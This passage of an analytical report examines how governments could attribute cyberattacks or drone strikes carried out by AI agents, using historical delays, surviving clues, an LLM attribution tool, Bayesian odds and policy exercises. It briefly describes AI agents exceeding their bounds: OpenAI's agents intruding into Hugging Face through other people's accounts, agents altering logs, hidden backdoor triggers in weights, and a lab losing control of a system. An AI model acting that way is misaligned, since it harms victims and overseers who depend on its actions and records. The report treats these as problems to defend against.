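| Sony Pictures, a film studio | 24 November 2014 | 17 December, US officials to the press | 19 December 2014, FBI: North Korea | 25 |
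| WannaCry, a worm that demanded ransoms | 12 May 2017 | 14 June, press report of an NSA assessment | 19 December 2017, White House: North Korea | 221 |
| NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 | 1 July, Ukraine's security service | 15 February 2018, UK and US: Russia's military | 233 |
| SolarWinds, spying through software updates | 13 December 2020 | 5 January, US agencies: "likely Russian in origin" | 15 April 2021, White House: Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |
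| Viasat, satellite modems disabled as Russia invaded Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 24 March, US officials to the press | 10 May 2022, US, UK and EU: Russia | 75 |

The Viasat date is the date of a US government alert that Kuehn (2023) cites. The SolarWinds count starts on the day the operation became public, many months after the intrusion began.

The Sony attribution was probably quick because of intelligence work done before the attack. The FBI's statement cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and internet addresses linked to North Korea, which some outside experts found unconvincing. American newspapers later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years. A government that wanted to trace a hostile action by a neighbour's AI system within days would similarly need intelligence sources in place beforehand.

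The press reported an NSA assessment blaming North Korea for WannaCry 33 days after the attack, and the White House publicly blamed North Korea 188 days after that report. The NSA reportedly had only moderate confidence in June, so officials may have spent some of the intervening time strengthening the case, but some of the delay was probably political. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) treats naming the attacker as a complex process with its own stages and trade-offs. A public statement may reveal how a government identified the attacker or provoke the accused state, and officials may want to secure allies' support or prepare sanctions first.

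In the Olympic Destroyer case, the delay was mostly of this second kind. American newspapers reported the intelligence agencies' view 15 days after the opening ceremony. The US and Britain formally accused Russia on 19 October 2020, 983 days after the ceremony.

Hackers breached Germany's air traffic control service in August 2024, and the media soon suggested that Russia was responsible. The government did not officially blame the Russian group APT28 until 2025, according to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026).

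EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* measures the time from the start of an incident to its public attribution. Most attributions come within four months, but some take 50 months or longer. Official and legal attributions are slower than leaks by officials or claims by the attackers themselves. Most delays since 2022 are short partly because the data include security companies' reports and claims by attackers such as ransomware gangs. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody has attributed, since these have no delay to measure. Three of the five cases in the table took more than four months to attribute.

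The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was attributed seven days after it ended, which looks fast by comparison, but OpenAI had found much of the evidence in its own systems. The depot's owners would care mainly about how soon they could reach a conclusion, because they could act on it without publishing it. If they needed allies, they would also need time to persuade them. The American statement of 7 October 2016 blaming Russia for the Democratic Party hack gave no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes, although private companies had accused Russia over the summer. Such a statement may be enough from a government with enough credibility, but a smaller state asking for military help would probably have to show more evidence.

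### Which clues survive when an agent does the work

Human intruders have given themselves away through their regular working hours, mistakes and preferred tools. If an AI agent carries out the intrusion, the same traces may reveal more about the model than about its operator.

| Clue | Example from human intruders | When an agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Chinese officers whom the US charged in 2014 switched off their servers' requests for instructions at lunch, overnight and at weekends | Weak, because agents work all day, except where a person steps in |
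| Language | The Careto spying program contained Spanish slang | Weak, because models can write in many languages |
| Typing habits | Frequent typing errors in common commands suggest an unskilled intruder | Weak, because a model makes few such errors |
| Reused tools | Stuxnet and Duqu shared rare code | Weaker, because a model can write new tools for each attack |
| Infrastructure | The domain name behind Olympic Destroyer | Strong if the operator arranged it, weak if the agent found it |
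| Money | Payments for servers and domain names | Strong if the operator paid |
| Beneficiaries | A dispute with the victim | Unchanged for a directed act, of little use for an undirected one |

Rid and Buchanan say human intruders can easily fake working patterns and can fake language clues relatively easily, but they consider both worth examining. With an AI agent, these clues can be misleading even when nobody is trying to deceive. The stray Chinese comment in the intrusion of 10 May 2026 could reflect the operator's language or the model's training.

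Tradecraft, which the American guide ranks first, loses the most value as evidence when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. To use invented figures, suppose one group hides stolen files in an unusual way in 60% of its break-ins, and other intruders do so in 2%. Seeing the habit multiplies the odds that this group was responsible by 30. But if the habit comes from a model that shows it every time, and the group uses that model in 60% of its break-ins while other intruders use it in 20% of theirs, seeing the habit multiplies the odds by only 3. The habit becomes weaker evidence as more intruders rent the same few models. The guide's reason for trusting habits also no longer holds, because an operator can change an agent's habits by switching to another model.

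Operators leave some traces of their working hours. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved the main steps, and the pauses while agents waited for approval might show when somebody was working. Agents also make revealing mistakes. OpenAI's agents, for example, left the name of the company's server in the evidence.

Infrastructure and payments remain useful evidence because somebody usually has to rent the servers and pay for the model. A provider or payment company may keep records that the agent cannot reach. The exception is an agent that works through other people's accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

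Asking who gains also remains useful, but many governments may gain from an attack, including a government that planted the clues. If nobody seems to gain, that is some evidence of an accident. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) suggests that messages between the attacker and the victim after an incident can help reveal motives. An AI agent can write such messages too, so investigators would first have to establish whether a person had approved them.

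Hard-to-get knowledge and equipment may be the best remaining clues to an operator's identity. Stuxnet needed precise details of Iran's centrifuges, and its makers would have had to test it on centrifuges of the same type. An AI agent might write such code, but someone would still have to supply the centrifuges for testing it.

### Software that names the attacker

Researchers have begun to automate the comparison of new attacks with those of known groups. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that searches 2,199 published reports on past attacks, passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, and prompts it to name the likely culprit and explain its choice.

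They tested it on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o first extracted the technical details of each attack, such as methods, tools, internet addresses and dates. The system then had to identify which of more than 150 known groups was responsible, without searching the web.

| Model naming the attacker | Right group first | Right group in first two | Right nation first | Right nation in first two |
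|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

These results are weaker than they look because Rani and Shukla counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 63% success rate over three attempts would mean only about 28% for one. The attempts probably tended to agree, so the true rate for a single attempt should lie between 28% and 63%. The test also used only 30 reports, so chance could have moved the 63% figure a long way in either direction.

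An attacker's nation is easier to identify than its group because most public attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Two of the mistakes that Rani and Shukla describe were between groups from the same country. APT28 was confused with APT29, both Russian, and Lazarus with Kimsuky, both North Korean. Such a mistake may not matter much to a government deciding how to respond to another state.

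The system also started from the work of security companies' analysts, who had found the intrusions, recovered the programs and often recognised them. In one case, the evidence included Crimson RAT, a spying program that analysts already associated with the Pakistan-linked group APT36. A victim facing an unfamiliar intruder has no such list of identified programs.

The test measures agreement with the companies that wrote the reports, so it cannot show whether those companies were right. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) reviewed notable attacks and found that investigators had no standard method or common measure of confidence. Some companies publish their own definitions of confidence levels, and Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the American intelligence scale. AI systems are also hard to compare with one another. *LLM-Based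 Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on AI agents for security work and found that their tests were often not comparable.

Rani and Shukla's experiment measured accuracy and the quality of the written explanations, so it doesn't show whether the software saves time. The best evidence that AI saves time is Hugging Face's estimate that a model read the company's logs in hours instead of days. Faster log analysis would help most in the first week. For WannaCry, even instant analysis could have saved only the first 33 of 221 days, because the NSA's assessment was public by then. AI does not obviously shorten the search for an informant, a police request for a foreign company's records, or negotiations between allies over a joint statement.

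In the depot case the neighbour admits owning the aircraft, so nobody needs software that picks a group from a list. It could also do harm in a case like the July intrusion. OpenAI's agents belonged to no known group, but software that had to choose one would have named one anyway, perhaps with a fluent explanation. Before relying on such software, a government should test it on attacks that no listed group carried out and count how often it gives no answer.

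## Combining the evidence before a decision is due

Governments often name a culprit long before investigators have finished, as Poland did in September 2025. Leaders facing an attack by an AI system would probably have only a few hours or days to decide, and much of the best evidence would reach them later.

The table gives rough times for each kind of evidence. The times for wreckage, logs and provider records draw on real cases, and the rest are estimates.

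| Evidence | When it becomes available | Shows the operator? | Shows direction? | Faked or lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Type and maker in a day or two | Well, if only one army has the weapon | Hardly | Hard to fake if the parts are new and exclusive, easy if anyone can buy them |
| Memory from the wreck | Weeks or months | Well | Well, if it holds the target list or last command | Often burnt or encrypted |
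| Logs from a seized machine | Days to decode, weeks to analyse fully | Well, through accounts and keys | Very well, if the instructions survive | The agent or operator can alter them or save nothing |
| Records the operator hands over | Whenever it chooses | Well, since handing them over is an admission | Very well if genuine | Easy to forge |
| Model fingerprint | Hours or days, with reference samples | Poorly for a public model, well for a secret one | Not at all | Rewording hides a style, and an unknown model matches nothing |
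| Audit of the weights | Days or weeks after recovery | Poorly | Well if it finds a trigger, poorly if not | A skilled planter can hide a backdoor |
| Behaviour | Hours, though later moves take days | Poorly | Somewhat | Easy to stage |
| Intercepted communications | Minutes to weeks | Well | Very well, if somebody voices the order | Callers can act a part, and an order on a memory card leaves nothing to hear |
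| Provider's logs | Days or weeks, if the provider helps | Well, unless somebody stole the account | Very well | Missing if the operator runs its own model |

In the first three days after an air attack, the victim can expect to have wreckage, radar tracks and perhaps an intercepted communication. Only the communication is likely to reveal much about any order to attack. Nuclear laboratories and cyber investigators have usually needed weeks or months to produce their most useful findings.

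The table would be too optimistic if AI made forgery very easy, as some writers expect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-made disinformation could make confident attribution impossible, which would weaken deterrence because an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. That worry seems fair for voice recordings and transcripts, which bear most on direction, but too strong for identifying the operator, since disinformation doesn't change the serial numbers in a wreck. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) calls the effect on attribution unclear, because AI can help analysts process large amounts of information but can also imitate another attacker's style.

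### The twenty drones in numbers

An analyst can use the odds rule to combine what the victim knows three days after the twenty drones crossed its border and destroyed the radar. The army that owns the drones still denies ordering an attack. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

The analyst starts at even odds that somebody directed the strike. The army's ownership of the drones leaves those odds unchanged (a likelihood ratio of 1), because the army would own them whether or not somebody directed the strike.

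The radar was a valuable target. The probability of hitting it is again 0.6 for a planner, 0.1 for a fault and 0.9 for a misread instruction to find radars. Suppose the drones had flown past two other working radars, so the analyst thinks a fault is seven times as likely as a misread instruction. The probability of hitting this radar without an order is then 0.2, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. Another innocent explanation is that the system might have attacked the radar because the system was being tracked, and allowing for this would lower the ratio.

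No aircraft have flown through the gap in radar cover. If armies use such a gap by this point after half of the radar strikes they order, and almost never after accidental ones, the absence of flights roughly halves the odds that this strike was ordered.

On the third day a translator finds a telephone call from the evening before the strike, in which a staff officer seems to order it. The victim taps few lines, so if there was an order, the chance of recording such a call is only 0.20. If nobody gave an order, the chance of recording something that sounds like one is 0.01.

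| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds that the strike was directed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The army owns the drones | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Valuable target | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| No follow-up attack | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Intercepted order, 0.20 against 0.01 | 20 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| The same intercept, 0.20 against 0.05 | 4 instead of 20 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

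The last row allows for the possibility that the intercept was planted or misread, which raises the 0.01 to 0.05. The analyst's chance of being wrong then rises from about 3% to 14%, although the recording is the same. On the American scale, the judgement drops from "almost certain" to "very likely".

The 0.05 could easily be realistic. A third country might have staged the call, a translator might have mistaken a conditional plan for an order, or the officer might have been taking part in an exercise. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and American fighters took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. An eavesdropper who intercepted the transmission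 would not have had those checks.

The false-alarm rate also limits how much better listening can help. If false orders turn up 5% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 20 (1 divided by 0.05), even for a victim that hears every real order. Checking the call's origin may therefore help more than tapping more lines.

The starting estimate also matters. An analyst who began at 20% would reach 27% before the intercept and 88% after it, or 60% if the intercept is doubtful. One who began at 80% would reach 86% before the intercept and 99% after it, or 96% if it is doubtful. Leaders should ask for results from several starting estimates, because these two analysts would largely agree after a clean intercept but would still disagree substantially after a doubtful one.

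### Clues that share a source

The analyst multiplied the odds by 3 only once for the choice of target, although twelve drones hit the radar. All twelve ran the same software with the same settings, so whatever sent one to the radar, a planner or a fault, probably sent the others too. Multiplying by 3 for each drone would have treated the hits as independent and given odds of more than 500,000 to 1.

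Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. For two pieces of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$, the combined ratio is

$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid U)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, D)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, U)}$

The right-hand fraction is the probability of finding $E_2$ given $E_1$ if the strike was directed, divided by the same probability if it was undirected. The ratio for the missing follow-up is conditional in this way, because it depends on how often planners who had just destroyed a radar would use the gap.

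Suppose the victim finds another call on the same tapped line, in which another officer confirms the order. This may add little, because somebody who had planted the first call would probably have planted a confirmation too. If the chance of hearing the confirmation, once the victim has heard the order, is 0.5 when the order was real and 0.4 when it was false, the second call multiplies the odds by only 1.25. That raises them from 6 to 1 (86%) to 7.5 to 1 (88%). Treating the calls as independent, with the cautious ratio of 4 for each, would overstate the odds as 1.5 × 4 × 4, or 24 to 1 (96%).

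Copies of one clue add no new evidence. If an ally reports the same call and a newspaper then publishes a leak of the ally's report, the victim has three documents but only one piece of evidence. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which AI tools hide this kind of repetition from a commander. One assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The commander sees three consistent products, all based on an event that never happened. Something similar could happen to the intercept if several agencies translated it with the same model and all received the same mistranslation.

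A practical safeguard is to group the evidence by source before multiplying anything. Everything the neighbour hands over belongs in one group, because a government willing to forge a transcript would also forge a matching flight log. Everything from one tapped line belongs in another group. The most valuable addition is a record kept by someone else, as in the KAL 007 inquiry.

### Exercises on attacks of unknown origin

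No government has publicly had to make such a decision about an AI system, so the best available evidence of how leaders would behave comes from exercises. In RAND's 2025 "robot insurgency" exercises, four groups of 11 to 14 players each met for two hours. Smith and colleagues list 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

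The organisers reported deaths in Los Angeles and similar attacks worldwide, but at first did not say who was responsible. All four groups spent time debating who was most likely responsible. Players thought a terrorist attack might call for a broad coalition that included China.

The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. The capabilities they wished for included a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional.

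Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025), describe three exercises at CSIS with different levels of certainty about the attacker. The attacks were conventional cyberattacks, but the participants again played cabinet members.

| Suspect | Attack | Attribution | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout, a few indirect deaths | Private firms disagreed, and the NSA had no view yet | Split between accusing Russia at once and waiting |
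| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, thousands ill, some deaths | Low confidence | Cautious at first, then absorbed by China's moves against Taiwan |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, thousands of deaths | High confidence | Immediate calls for military strikes |

One player summed up the dilemma as "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." The exercises can't show how much of the difference came from attribution, because the death toll and the strength of the suspect also changed. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run games that vary one factor at a time.

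Low confidence troubled players less in the China exercise than in the Russia exercise, apparently because China was moving against Taiwan at the same time. This political context took the place of evidence about the attack. Analysts can reasonably include such context in their starting odds, but they would be wrong to count it again as a new clue.

Most players in all three CSIS exercises said that the attacker's intent did not matter, while the RAND players wanted to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. The two groups were probably answering different questions. In the CSIS exercises, a state had deliberately broken into a water plant, and the doubt was whether it meant to kill people. One player argued that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows that people will die. These answers are little evidence of how leaders would treat a state whose software had acted without an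 order.

Participants in more recent exercises had similar difficulties. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China stirred up unrest over AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) reports that players struggled to decide on attribution and response quickly enough to be useful. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on what the model's developer chose to tell them, much as the victim of the drones would have to rely on the neighbouring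 army.

IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to the drone case. In the simulation, ambiguous intelligence suggested that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, and signs of foreign interference appeared later.

Exercises also depend on the assumptions of the people who design them. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises news media for treating a frightening scenario as evidence of a threat.

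### When waiting is worth it

How sure leaders need to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *W* be the harm of retaliating against a neighbour that ordered nothing, and *F* the harm of leaving an ordered strike unanswered. If *p* is the probability that the strike was directed, retaliating does less expected harm when

$p > \frac{W}{W + F}$

If wrongful retaliation would be nine times as bad, because it could start a war, the threshold is 90%. In the drone case, the clean intercept, at 97%, would meet that threshold, but the doubtful one, at 86%, would not. Neither would justify force by itself, since the law and the risk of escalation also matter, but a few percentage points in the false-alarm rate could determine whether the evidence meets the threshold.

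Early accusations often turn out to be wrong or remain in doubt, which is a reason to wait. Edwards (2017) recalls that Russia was first blamed for the flood of traffic that overwhelmed Estonia's internet in 2007. Russia denied responsibility, and Estonia eventually fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian. Russia may still have taken part, but the fine shows how far the evidence fell short of the accusation. In July 2026 Hugging Face would have gained a great deal by waiting, because a week after the attack ended the company had the operator's name and a plausible explanation.

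Waiting is most valuable when the result could change the decision. Suppose the victim of the drones has no intercept and puts the probability of an ordered strike at 60%, and a laboratory expects to read the target list from a wreck within two weeks. If the chance of finding the radar on the list is again 0.8 after an ordered strike and 0.05 after an accident, finding it would raise the probability to 96%, and not finding it would lower it to 24%. The two results are about equally likely, and either would give leaders a much clearer choice. But if 60% of ordinary patrols carry the radar on their lists, the result would move the probability only to 67% or 43%. With a threshold of 90%, leaders would do the same thing either way and should not delay for that test.

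Delaying a decision is hardest to justify when the attack is preparing the way for something else. On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, set during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It concentrated on ports and disrupted them for three to five days. CSIS's *Red Kraken* argues that the attacker's gain came from delay and uncertainty while Washington was trying to decide and mobilise. Spending those days waiting for laboratory results would have given the attacker the delay it wanted.

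This argument is weaker if nothing follows the attack. In the drone case, if the gap in radar cover stays empty, an order is less likely, and waiting does less harm because the neighbour isn't using the time. If aircraft start to assemble near the border, the victim has more reason to suspect an order and less time to confirm it.

Delay also risks another attack before analysts have understood the last one. *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, in The Indian Express, reports that the Indian cybersecurity agency found AI tools had cut the length of one criminal campaign from days to a few hours. Meanwhile, runtime logs expire, and a neighbour that ordered the strike gets more time to prepare false records. An aggressor that sees no response may conclude that blaming its software works.

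The victim can take many useful steps without knowing who gave an order. It can replace the radar cover, put its air defences on alert, ask allies and providers to preserve their recordings and logs, and demand that the neighbour ground its drones. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that Washington and Beijing set up a standing channel for AI incidents before a crisis, with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Their model is the two countries' existing consultations on military encounters at sea. A similar channel would let a neighbour report a malfunction while its drones were still in the air. Such a report would be harder to fake convincingly than an explanation offered two days later.

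While it waits, the victim can also test the neighbour by asking to send inspectors within, say, three days. Suppose the neighbour has an 80% chance of refusing if it ordered the strike and a 50% chance if it did not, since an innocent army also has secrets to protect. A refusal would raise the probability that it ordered the strike from 60% to 71%, and consent would lower it to 38%, even before the inspectors began work.
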